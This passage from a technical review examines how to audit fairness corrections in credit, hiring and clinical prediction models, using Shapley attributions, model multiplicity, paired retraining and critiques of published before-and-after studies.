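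This problem is limited because the auditor can divide the gap in decisions instead of the gap in scores. The decision is 1 when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and 0 otherwise. Applying the Shapley formula to the four cases assigns each input 25 percentage points of the 50-point gap. The mean of a yes-or-no decision is its approval rate, so comparing means loses nothing. The proof is a good reason not to rely on score attributions alone when the organization applies a cutoff.

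A more ordinary version of the problem arises when one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores that average 600 points, with standard deviations of 40 and 60. If the lender approves people above 660, it approves about 7% of the first group and 16% of the second.

Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, include this effect in their measure of unfairness. They consider linear models with inputs that are normally distributed within each group. Let $S$ be the protected attribute, $\gamma$ its weight, and $m_S$ the group average of everything else in the score. Unfairness is then

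$$U=\underbrace{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(m_S)}_{\text{indirect}}+\underbrace{2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,m_S)}_{\text{interaction}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma_S)}_{\text{structural}}$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the scores within a group. The structural part is the new one, and in the example just given it is the only part that isn't zero.

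The interaction part shows how a correction offsets one influence with another. The baseline hiring score has only an indirect part, which is 0.25. The correction that uses sex, $x_1-0.5z$, keeps that indirect part and adds a direct part of 0.25 and an interaction part of −0.5, so the total is zero.

Tierny and colleagues also divide the indirect unfairness among individual inputs. Their simplified version omits the joint terms between pairs of inputs, which they expect to be small in many cases. These terms are large when a correction works by offsetting, so the simplified version can mislead an auditor. For the group-blind hiring score, merit and the sport each contribute about 0.177, and their joint term is −0.354. The simplified version would give 0.354 for a model with no unfairness, more than the baseline's 0.25. Their appendix gives the formula with the joint terms.

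Their own correction adjusts a model's constant separately for each group to remove the gap in means, then multiplies all the other weights within a group by the same factor to equalize the spread. For the groups with standard deviations of 40 and 60, the factors would be 1.25 and 0.83. If an input gained weight relative to the others, that would suggest something else had changed.

The correction can also be partial. A lender that wants to keep a share $\varepsilon$ of the original unfairness uses the score

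$$f_\varepsilon=\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,f+(1-\sqrt{\varepsilon})\,f_{\text{fair}}$$

Because $U$ is in squared units, a correction that keeps a quarter of the unfairness moves each prediction halfway to its fully corrected value. By additivity, each attribution also moves exactly half as far as it would under the full correction.

Tierny and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between the groups' cumulative score distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1.

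| Prediction task | Protected attribute | Baseline | Attribute dropped | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | Black share of population | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Law students' grades | Race | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| A vital sign in intensive care | Ethnicity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Dropping the attribute removed most of the unfairness in the law school model but very little in the other two, which suggests that most of the unfairness in those two came through other inputs. In the crime data, the full correction lowered the average share of variance explained within groups from 0.46 to 0.38. It also requires knowing each person's group when the model makes a prediction, so US lenders could not use it for race.

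### Predicting the group from the attributions

Mougan and colleagues propose equal treatment, a stricter criterion than parity in the output. A model meets it if the full list of a person's attributions is statistically independent of the person's group. They take the idea from liberal political philosophy, which holds that institutions should treat people the same way whatever their group. Equal treatment guarantees demographic parity because the output is the sum of the attributions plus a constant.

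To test for it, they try to guess the group from the attributions:

1. Train the model on one third of the data.
2. Compute attributions for the second third, leaving out the protected attribute, and train a classifier they call an inspector to predict group membership from them.
3. Measure how well the inspector does on the last third.

Their measure is the AUC, the probability that the inspector gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. An AUC significantly above 0.5 is evidence against equal treatment. Because the test doesn't require true outcomes, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) recommends using attributions to check deployed models before anyone knows whether their predictions were right.

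On simulated data, the inspector's result depended on the model as well as the inputs. One input was associated with the protected attribute but irrelevant to the outcome. A classifier given the raw inputs could identify the group, but the inspector stayed near 0.5 because the model barely used that input.

Mougan and colleagues then trained tree-based models on US census data and compared pairs of racial groups. The table gives the AUC for guessing the group from the model's output alone and from all the attributions.

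| Prediction task | Groups | Output alone | All attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Income | Black and Mixed | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Employment | Black and Other | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Same address a year earlier | Asian and Mixed | 0.51 | 0.75 |

In the last four rows, the outputs reveal almost nothing about race, so a demographic parity test would detect little disparity, but the attributions still separate the groups. When groups in the income data were assigned randomly, the inspector scored 0.501, so the results are not an artifact of the method. An auditor can also examine which attributions the inspector relies on. In the income data, education was a strong signal of race and hours worked was a weaker one.

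Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, treats an AUC above chance as proof that a model treats groups differently, even if they get the same outcomes. This is true by definition, but the definition is strict. The baseline hiring score uses only merit, which is relevant and accurately measured, yet it fails the test because men and women differ in measured merit. With normal distributions, the best possible inspector would have an AUC of 0.79. After the group-blind correction, the AUC for the score falls to 0.5, but the AUC for the attributions rises to 0.98 because the inspector can now use the attribution for the sport, which predicts sex much better than merit does.

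A rise like that is useful evidence that a correction works through proxies, but the AUC doesn't measure the size of a proxy's influence. In a linear model, an attribution is a rescaled copy of the input, so the sport's attribution would predict an applicant's sex equally well whether its weight was −0.001 or −0.526. To tell a trivial influence from a large one, an auditor needs to know how many points each feature contributes to the gap.

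The AUC also depends on the choice of inspector. Across five kinds of income model, it was between 0.63 and 0.66 when the inspector was a decision tree, and between 0.77 and 0.82 when it was logistic regression. A low AUC may only mean that the inspector was weak, so a before-and-after comparison should use the same kind of inspector for both models.

### Dividing by group first

None of these methods shows whether an input widens a gap by helping one group or by hurting the other. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) addresses this with two rounds of Shapley values. The first round treats the groups as the players and divides a measure such as the true positive rate between men and women. The second round divides each group's share among the inputs. An input's part of the gap is the difference between its contributions to the two groups' shares.

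They applied this to the gap in true positive rates on the Adult data, with a classifier that used age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. They then corrected the model for equalized odds by adjusting its decisions after training. The table shows their Shapley results converted to percentage points, where positive numbers favor men.

| Input | Part of the gap before correction | After correction |
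|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 1 |
| Weekly hours | 14 | 0 |
| Years of education | 3 | 0 |
| Marital status | −15 | 1 |
| Whole gap | 24 | 2 |

Before the correction, age widened the gap almost entirely by raising men's share. Marital status raised both shares, but women's more, so it narrowed the gap. On the same dataset, Begley and colleagues found instead that marital status was a major source of disparity. However, they divided a different gap, the one in positive predictions for everybody, and their model had 12 inputs. They also fill in missing inputs from the population, while Amri-Jouidel and colleagues drop them. A statement that marital status "causes" a disparity therefore means little unless the gap and the method are named.

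Dividing by group also raises the question of which group the correction made worse off. From the reported totals and the numbers of high earners of each sex, we can calculate that the true positive rate fell from about 84% to 69% for men and rose from about 60% to 66% for women. The gap narrowed mostly because the model missed more high-earning men.

Unlike in the hiring example, each input's share of the disparity shrank to almost nothing, leaving no large shares to cancel each other out. This may result from the method. If Amri-Jouidel and colleagues reapplied the correction to every subset of inputs, each subset would have almost no disparity, so the shares would have to be small whatever the full model did.

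Their method also includes a significance test for each input. Before the correction, the parts for age, hours and marital status differed significantly from zero, but the part for education did not. After the correction, none did. To check that this didn't depend on the Shapley formula, they repeated the analysis with four related rules for dividing a total. All five rules gave the same result for age and hours, and four gave the same result for marital status. The test took about 8 minutes for all five rules. Resampling the test data 1,000 times took roughly an hour and a half per rule and led to the same conclusions. Both approaches treat the trained model as fixed, so their margins of error account only for the choice of people in the test data.

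## Telling a real shift from retraining noise

Margins of error calculated as if the trained model were fixed don't include retraining noise. An auditor who compares one baseline model with one corrected model can't tell that noise from an effect of the correction.

### Equally accurate models that divide credit differently

Suppose the best possible credit score is $x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is an applicant's income and $x_2$ describes house prices in the applicant's postcode. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9. A model that uses $(1+d)\,x_1+(1-d)\,x_2$ instead differs from the best score by $d(x_1-x_2)$, so its mean squared difference from that score is

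$$d^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1-x_2)^2\bigr]=2d^2(1-\rho)$$

With $d=0.5$ this is 0.05, about 1.3% of the score's variance, yet income has three times the weight of house prices. Setting $d=-0.5$ reduces accuracy by the same amount and gives house prices three times the weight of income. If the baseline were the first of these models and the corrected model the second, the attribution of house prices would triple, and an auditor could easily report that the correction had shifted reliance onto a proxy for race.

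Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) defines it as the existence of many equally good models that differ in their predictions for individuals or in other properties. Equally fair models can also make different decisions. The set of near-best models is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

Some training methods, such as gradient boosting, make the problem worse. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that when two inputs carry nearly the same signal, tiny numerical differences determine which one the first tree uses. The remaining signal then slightly favors that input, so later trees tend to use it again. Adding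 trees strengthens the effect, and a single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of all the methods they tried.

Models that fit almost equally well can differ even in the sign of an attribution. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, trained models to imitate COMPAS risk scores and compared a 22-year-old Black defendant with no prior offenses to a 54-year-old white defendant with three. In the best-fitting model, race helped to explain why the younger man's score was higher, but in some models whose loss was within 2% of the minimum, race had the opposite sign. In every model within that range, age raised his score and mattered most. These were imitations with seven inputs, so they don't settle how COMPAS itself works, but they show that a single well-fitting model can establish little about the role of race.

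Similar results appear in broader comparisons. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) ranked the inputs of the ten best models on each of 81 datasets and found that the rankings differed substantially for some inputs. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found that explanations varied widely even between models that differed only in their starting weights.

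### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can have three desirable properties at once:

- It is faithful if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- It is stable if it stays the same when the developer retrains the model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

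To prove this, suppose income has the larger attribution in one trained model and house prices in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put house prices first, which is a contradiction.

The result rests mostly on the premise that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues show that they do if the data and the training method treat the two inputs interchangeably, so that swapping the columns would only swap their roles in the trained model. Each input then ranks first in half of all retrainings. The result also holds for conditional Shapley values when the inputs have equal effects and symmetric causal positions.

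### When an audit is a coin flip

Caraker and colleagues apply this result to fairness audits. They conclude that when a proxy and a harmless input are correlated and have similar average importance, either is equally likely to rank higher in a single trained model, so two auditors who each train their own copy will disagree half the time.

The conclusion needs nearly equal importance, not just correlation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two inputs' average importance over many retrainings, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one retraining to the next. If the differences are roughly normal, the less important input comes out ahead with probability

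$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% only when $\Delta$ is zero. The fairness theorem's stated condition is looser, since for a single model it admits gaps of up to roughly two standard deviations. By the formula, the order would reverse only 16% of the time at one standard deviation and about 2% at two.

Caraker and colleagues checked the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets:

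| Importance gap $\Delta/\sigma$ | Pairs | Predicted reversals | Observed reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 674 | 40% | 18% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 23% | 23% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 13% | 15% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Above 3 | 113 | 0% | 0% |

A proxy whose importance clearly differs from that of the inputs it correlates with will keep its place in the ranking, so the coin-flip conclusion does not apply to it. In loan data from LendingClub, for example, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much to the predictions, and their order never reversed. By contrast, two measurements of tumor size in a breast cancer dataset have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed in 48% of comparisons.

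Close pairs matter when a lender has to give reasons for its decisions. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models in a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model the lender used.

They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted models on each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one pair of correlated inputs changed order in more than 10% of retrainings. The rate was 93% among datasets with 20 or more inputs and 35% among smaller ones. These rates count any dataset with at least one unstable pair, so most pairs in a dataset may still be stable. In a separate test on the Adult income data, only 10 of 91 pairs were that unstable.

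Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models would detect only about a third of the pairs that truly reverse 10% of the time. But testing many pairs also produces false alarms. A pair that truly reverses 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so a dataset with 20 such independent pairs would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable. These false alarms may explain part of the difference between large and small datasets.

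### Averaging over many models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train about 25 models independently and average their attributions. Averaging over $M$ models divides the variance by $M$. To keep reversals of a pair's average order below 5%, the auditor needs

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a pair with $\Delta/\sigma=0.35$, this gives 23 models. In a test on synthetic data, averaging over 25 models cut reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. The models need only differ in their random seeds. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that plain averaging over seeds raised the stability of rankings from 0.38 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A more elaborate method that deliberately varied the models raised it to 0.93.

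Averaging over 25 models is not always enough. The two tumor measurements still changed order 30% of the time, and the formula gives an estimate of about 120 models for that pair. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so every average of that size probably used the same 50.

The other drawback is that some inputs will tie. If two inputs are equally important on average, neither should rank higher. Caraker and colleagues recommend declaring a tie when the average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and reporting the inputs' combined importance. A larger difference doesn't make a single model's ranking reliable, although they say it does. With 25 models, a difference of 1.96 standard errors corresponds to $\Delta/\sigma=0.39$, at which 35% of retrained models would still reverse the order.

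A tie between salary and bonus is harmless because a lender may use either. But income and postcode may be interchangeable for predicting repayment even though only postcode is a proxy for race, so a tie between them leaves the audit's main question open.

Laberge and colleagues are stricter and accept only statements that hold for every near-best model. In the COMPAS example, an auditor could say that age raised the defendant's score but could make no claim about race. This standard suits claims about any model the lender might reasonably have trained. Averages are better for measuring the typical effect of a correction, which can be real even if it doesn't appear after every retraining.

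### One deployed model or a correction method

Whether an auditor needs to retrain a model depends on the question. To find out what a deployed model relies on, an auditor needs only that model, because it is one fixed function. Two auditors who examine it with the same settings should get the same answer, apart from sampling error in the attribution software. Retraining noise appears only when each auditor trains a new copy.

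Averaging attributions across models can give the wrong reason for an individual decision. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender cite income and the debt-to-income ratio jointly as reasons for a rejection if the two tie across 25 models. But the lender used only one of those models to reject the applicant. If that model relied almost entirely on the debt-to-income ratio, averaging in the other 24 would misstate the reason.

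Testing whether a correction method shifts reliance requires repeated training, because the question is about a training procedure. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) similarly distinguishes between explaining a fixed model and explaining the learner that produces models. A lender that has replaced one model with another can truthfully say that the new one relies less on postcode, but to say that the correction caused the change, it has to show that the change recurs when it retrains both models.

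### The paired retraining design

The auditor can separate the correction's effect from retraining noise by giving both models the same luck each time:

1. Choose a random seed and a training sample. Train the baseline and the corrected model with both.
2. Compute both models' attributions for a fixed set of people, with the same reference sample and software settings.
3. Subtract the baseline's attribution from the corrected model's, input by input.
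4. Repeat with new seeds and samples, perhaps 25 times, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of each difference.
5. Do the same for the combined attribution of each group of correlated inputs.

Suppose postcode's attribution rises by an average of 0.06 over 25 pairs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is $0.05/\sqrt{25}=0.01$. With 24 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 2.06 standard errors on each side:

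$$0.06\pm2.06\times0.01\approx0.04\text{ to }0.08$$

The interval excludes zero, so this is good evidence that the correction raises postcode's attribution on average. But if the differences are normally distributed, about 12% of pairs would show a fall, so an auditor who trained only one pair could have reported the opposite effect.

Pairing helps because much of the noise affects both models. Suppose each model's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.08, and paired attributions have a correlation of 0.8. Their difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Without pairing it would be 0.11, and the interval would be more than twice as wide. The same seed won't always give both models the same random draws, since a correction may use random numbers in a different order, but the shared training sample should still help.

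The example assumes that the 25 pairs are independent. If each training sample is a random 80% of one dataset, the samples overlap heavily and the simple interval is too narrow. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* adds a correction term $c$ to the variance for this reason. With $K$ pairs and a standard deviation $s$, the standard error becomes

$$s\sqrt{\tfrac1K+c}$$

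A common choice for $c$ is the number of records left out divided by the number used, which is 0.25 here. The correction depends on strong assumptions that often fail, but it usually gives a better estimate than ignoring the overlap. The table shows how much the choice matters, along with two other variations.

| Calculation | 95% interval for the rise in postcode's attribution |
|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 0.039 to 0.081 |
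| Unpaired models, 25 of each kind | 0.015 to 0.105 |
| Pairs trained on overlapping 80% samples | 0.004 to 0.116 |
| Independent pairs, adjusted for testing 40 inputs | 0.023 to 0.097 |
| Likely range for one new pair | −0.045 to 0.165 |

An auditor who tests each of 40 inputs at the 5% level should expect two false alarms even if the fairness correction does nothing, so the threshold needs adjusting. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. An auditor who named postcode in the written expectation as the one input to watch can test it at the full 5% level and adjust only the tests for the other 39.

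Varying only the seed avoids the overlap, but the conclusion then applies only to that one training set. This method can also give false certainty. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a popular boosting program, 50 seeds produced 50 identical models, so an auditor would get a standard deviation of zero. When they trained it on different 80% samples instead, the order of many pairs became unstable again.

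The auditor must also explain results for the same people after each retraining. On the breast cancer data, 37% of pairs were unstable when Caraker and colleagues used a new test set for each retraining, compared with 23% when they kept the test set fixed.

The software that estimates Shapley values can also add noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, varied the training seed and the reference sample separately. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, and resampling the reference data caused more on large ones. Fixing the reference sample removes most of the disagreement caused by resampling. Some versions of SHAP also choose random sets of inputs in a way the user's seed doesn't control, so it's worth running the explanation twice on the same model to see how much the attributions change.

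Group totals are often steadier than their parts. In the income and house price example, the two weights add up to 2 in every model, even though training divides them differently. The auditor should add the signed attributions for each person before taking absolute values, so that opposite effects cancel as they do in the model. If the group's total clearly rises but the intervals for income and house prices are both wide, the correction has moved reliance into the group, and the auditor would need to retrain more models to tell which input gained. The total can also stay steady when reliance really shifts from income to house prices, so the auditor should report the individual differences as well.

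### Changes in size and changes in rank

Many comparisons use a rank correlation, which is 1 if both models put the inputs in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. This measure ignores how far each attribution moved. The table compares two invented corrections:

| Input | Baseline | Correction 1 | Correction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Postcode | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
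| Debt | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Time in job | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Age of account | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with baseline | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Correction 1 removes 80% of postcode's influence without changing the rank correlation, whereas Correction 2 changes the influence of two minor inputs by 0.02 each and lowers the correlation to 0.6.

Hwang and colleagues found a similar contrast in real explanations. They compared repeated explanations of the same prediction and measured how often the differences exceeded those in a randomized benchmark. Almost none did when measured by size, but on one credit dataset, the top three inputs differed by more than the benchmark in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method. With one neural network, even the top input changed in 43% of comparisons.

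They conclude that measures of size can hide instability. That is a fair warning for a lender that tells applicants their top three reasons. But for an audit of a correction, the result is mainly a reason to distrust ranks, because the order changed so often even though the model had not. The size benchmark was also easy to stay below, because it came from dividing a fixed total among the inputs at random, so meeting it doesn't show that the attributions were stable.

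The signed difference in each input's attribution, or in its part of the gap, is therefore the better main measure because it has units, shows direction, and can be compared with the written expectation. A rank correlation can serve as a summary if the auditor also calculates it between two copies of the baseline. If that correlation is 0.7, the same value between the baseline and the corrected model is no evidence of a shift. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which measures the overlap between models' most important inputs, adds that even low agreement doesn't prove that two models work by different mechanisms.

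The usual significance test for a rank correlation doesn't help either, because it checks whether the correlation is zero. A significant result means only that the two rankings are related, and the correction may still have changed them. At least one clinical study has missed this distinction.

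## Before-and-after results on tabular data

A simulation gives the clearest test of whether a correction shifts a model's reliance onto a proxy, because the researchers write the decision rule and know which inputs are irrelevant. Grabowicz and colleagues ran two simulations in 2022, then applied the same corrections to three public datasets. Later studies cover more complex models and newer data, but it is harder to tell from them which inputs the influence moved to.

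### Making an irrelevant input a better proxy

Each simulation has a protected attribute $Z$ with two values and two other inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In the first, the past decisions discriminate directly:

$$P(\text{yes})=\sigma(X_1+X_2+Z+1)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the second, only $X_2$ matters, and it has a correlation of 0.5 with $Z$:

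$$P(\text{yes})=\sigma(X_2+1)$$

One figure caption in the paper gives $Z$ a weight of 1 in the second simulation too. This is almost certainly an error, since the main text and the appendix both give $Z$ a weight of zero, and Grabowicz and colleagues say that this simulation contains no discrimination. The weight matters for judging the corrections because, if it were 1, a corrected model that used $Z$ to help the disadvantaged group would be offsetting real discrimination.

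Grabowicz and colleagues gradually raised the correlation between $X_1$ and $Z$, trained logistic models on 30 samples, and measured each input's mean absolute Shapley value. In the second simulation, the demographic parity constraint gave the irrelevant $X_1$ more influence as it became a better proxy for $Z$. Constraints on equalized odds, true positive rates and error rates had similar effects.

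The earlier hiring example shows why this happens. Merit had a correlation of 0.5 with sex there, like $X_2$ with $Z$, and the irrelevant sport corresponds to $X_1$. If the sport has a correlation of $r$ with sex, the best linear score with equal means for men and women has the weights

$$\text{merit: }\frac{3r^2}{1+2r^2},\qquad \text{sport: }-\frac{1.5\,r}{1+2r^2}$$

| Correlation of sport with sex | Weight on merit | Weight on sport | Mean squared error |
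|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | −0.45 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | −0.53 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

With a weak proxy, the model can equalize the means only by mostly ignoring merit. With a better proxy, it can use merit and offset the difference through the sport. When the correlation reaches 1, the sport determines sex exactly, and the score equals $x_1-0.5z$, the correction that uses sex directly. Grabowicz and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their simulation, where the constrained models became more accurate as $X_1$ became a better proxy. Their absolute Shapley values can't show that $X_1$ counted against the advantaged group, but the linear example suggests that it did.

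Reweighing and calibrated equalized odds, by contrast, left the influence of $X_1$ and $X_2$ roughly steady and used $Z$ itself. Calibrated equalized odds uses each person's group to adjust predictions after training, so that a weighted mix of the two error rates is equal across groups. Both methods worked fairly well in the first simulation, where there was discrimination to offset. In the second, both were less accurate than the averaged model that Grabowicz and colleagues recommend.

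In the first simulation, the averaged model also had smaller disparities than the model that simply dropped $Z$, on every fairness measure tested. Accuracy comparisons are less informative in this simulation because the test outcomes came from the same discriminatory rule as the training data, so a model could score well by reproducing the discrimination.

### The same corrections on public datasets

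Grabowicz and colleagues then used COMPAS, German Credit and Adult. In each dataset they tracked the protected attribute and the two inputs most correlated with it:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Tracked inputs | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | Age, number of prior offenses | 30 |
| German Credit | Sex | Age, number of dependents | 30 |
| Adult | Sex | Being a husband, having a spouse in the armed forces | 10 |

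Most of the established corrections had a smaller demographic parity gap than the averaged model. But they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of at least one tracked input, and they were significantly less accurate. The averaged model kept the influence of both tracked inputs close to what it was in the uncorrected model. Grabowicz and colleagues conclude that the other methods induce indirect discrimination.

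The simulations support that conclusion better than the real data do. Under the researchers' definition, a correction can induce discrimination only if the original process had none. But to make the results easier to see, they made the COMPAS data more biased by deleting 500 records of African American defendants who did not reoffend. A constraint that changes an input's influence in this altered data may therefore be removing discrimination.

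In the Adult data, almost everyone recorded as a husband is a man, so a model can use that input as a partial proxy for sex. An auditor might well want the input's influence to fall, but under the preservation standard that would be a failure.

### Three datasets and four kinds of model

Those experiments used only logistic regression. Anderson and Visweswaran compared logistic regression with random forests, XGBoost and neural networks on three datasets. They corrected every model with exponentiated gradient reduction, constrained to equalize odds between Black and non-Black people. The first dataset comes from the development of UTICalc, a tool that helps clinicians estimate a child's risk of urinary tract infection. Its developers had included race as a predictor, and later analysis found that this encoded racial bias. The second dataset is COMPAS. The third covers patients with an irregular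 heartbeat who take blood thinners, and the models predict major bleeding within a year.

| Dataset | Inputs | Test cases | Equalized odds gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection | 7 | 387 | 0.294 to 0.536 | 0.033 to 0.159 |
| COMPAS | 9 | 2,037 | 0.309 to 0.401 | 0.029 to 0.065 |
| Major bleeding | 210 | 15,959 | 0.002 to 0.077 | 0.002 to 0.044 |

For each model, they ranked the inputs by mean absolute Shapley value before and after the correction and calculated the rank correlation:

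| Model | Urinary infection | COMPAS | Major bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The neural networks' rankings changed most on all three datasets, and the logistic regressions' rankings barely changed. With seven inputs, a correlation of 0.96 means that two adjacent inputs swapped places in the ranking.

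Retraining noise alone could make corrections appear to reshape complex models more than simple ones. Anderson and Visweswaran compared one baseline with one corrected model in each case. Without a retrained copy of each baseline, we can't tell how much of the drop to 0.61 came from the correction.

Another reason the infection network is a poor example is that its recall fell from 0.53 to 0.01 after correction. We can calculate from the reported rates that the baseline found 73 of the 138 infected children in the test set, while the corrected network flagged only five children, two of whom were infected. The ranking of inputs in such a model has little practical meaning. The other corrected infection models were not much more useful overall, since their accuracy was between 62% and 65% and flagging nobody would have been right 64% of the time.

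The bleeding data provide little evidence either way. Some of the baseline models already had almost equal results across groups, which left little to correct. The performance figures are also puzzling. Only 2.3% of the patients had a major bleed, but the logistic regression's accuracy, precision and recall (0.68, 0.67 and 0.70) are possible together only if about half of the test cases had one, so the data must have been rebalanced. If that involved copying patients' records before setting aside the test set, the same patients would appear in both the training and test sets. That could explain why the random forest had an AUC of 0.99 and the logistic regression only 0.74.

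Anderson and Visweswaran measured how much the rankings moved, but did not examine whether the inputs that rose were associated with race. Even a reliable drop in the rank correlation would not show this. In the infection data, race is itself one of the seven inputs, so the correlation could drop because race fell in the ranking or because a proxy for race rose.

### A significance test that runs backward

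Anderson and Visweswaran also applied the usual significance test for a rank correlation, in which the null hypothesis is that the correlation is zero. When they could not reject that hypothesis, they reported that the rankings differed significantly.

Failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true. With few inputs, the test may not rule out a correlation of zero even when two rankings are very similar. The table gives the approximate correlation two rankings need to pass the test.

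| Number of inputs | At the 1% level | At the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 210 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The test's result depends mostly on how many inputs the dataset has. On the infection data, XGBoost's correlation of 0.82 counted as a significant difference at the 1% level, and the random forest's 0.93 counted as one at the 0.1% level, although two swaps between adjacent ranks are enough to produce that figure. On the bleeding data, the neural network had a correlation of only 0.76 for non-Black patients, but the test classed its rankings as stable.

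A stricter significance level also produces more findings here, not fewer as it normally would, because it makes the null hypothesis harder to reject. Anderson and Visweswaran do caution that the test doesn't measure the size of a change, and they report the correlations, which remain useful as descriptions.

Retraining noise also makes the finding that corrections affect racial groups differently less certain. The random forest for infections had a correlation of 0.96 for Black patients and 0.86 for non-Black patients. With seven inputs, 0.96 corresponds to one swap in the ranking and 0.86 to a few. The difference between groups may be real, but a single pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

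### Pairs of inputs in simulated loans

The 2025 study *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* also used data with a known bias, but with more complex models. It simulated loan applicants from two groups. Group A was wealthier on average, and 60% of its members owned a house, compared with 30% in group B. Applicants with enough trust could join a network of peers who exchanged money, which mostly benefited group A.

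The researchers could also bias the decisions directly by multiplying group A's qualification scores by $1+\beta$ and group B's by $1-\beta$. At the highest setting, $\beta=0.6$, equally qualified applicants from the two groups got scores that differed by a factor of four. Combining four values of $\beta$ with four shares of group A applicants gave 16 scenarios. Exponentiated gradient reduction with a parity constraint had the best fairness score in all 16 when models were trained on the whole dataset at once, and in 15 when they were trained on a stream of new applicants. Automatic reweighing is much simpler but improved fairness less. It came second in nine of the 16 scenarios when models were trained on the whole dataset at once.

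To see how the parity constraint changed the models, the researchers computed attributions for pairs of inputs as well as single ones. The earlier model of income and postcode shows what a pairwise attribution measures. For a high earner from the east, the average output was 0.5 with nothing known, 0.7 with only income known, 0.4 with only postcode known, and 0.5 with both known. Income alone adds 0.2 and postcode alone subtracts 0.1, so without an interaction the output would be 0.6. The pair therefore gets

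$$0.5-0.7-0.4+0.5=-0.1$$

Ordinary Shapley values split this −0.1 equally between the two inputs. Keeping it separate could help an auditor find inputs that act as proxies only in combination, like the two facts in German Credit that together could apply only to men.

The correction generally spread influence over more pairs of inputs as well as more single inputs. In the least biased scenario, for example, loan history dominated the baseline, and other inputs gained influence under the constraint. In the most biased scenario, the loan amount lost much of its influence, but the strongest interaction remained. The researchers suggest that the constraint could not weaken the most predictive pairs without making the model too inaccurate.

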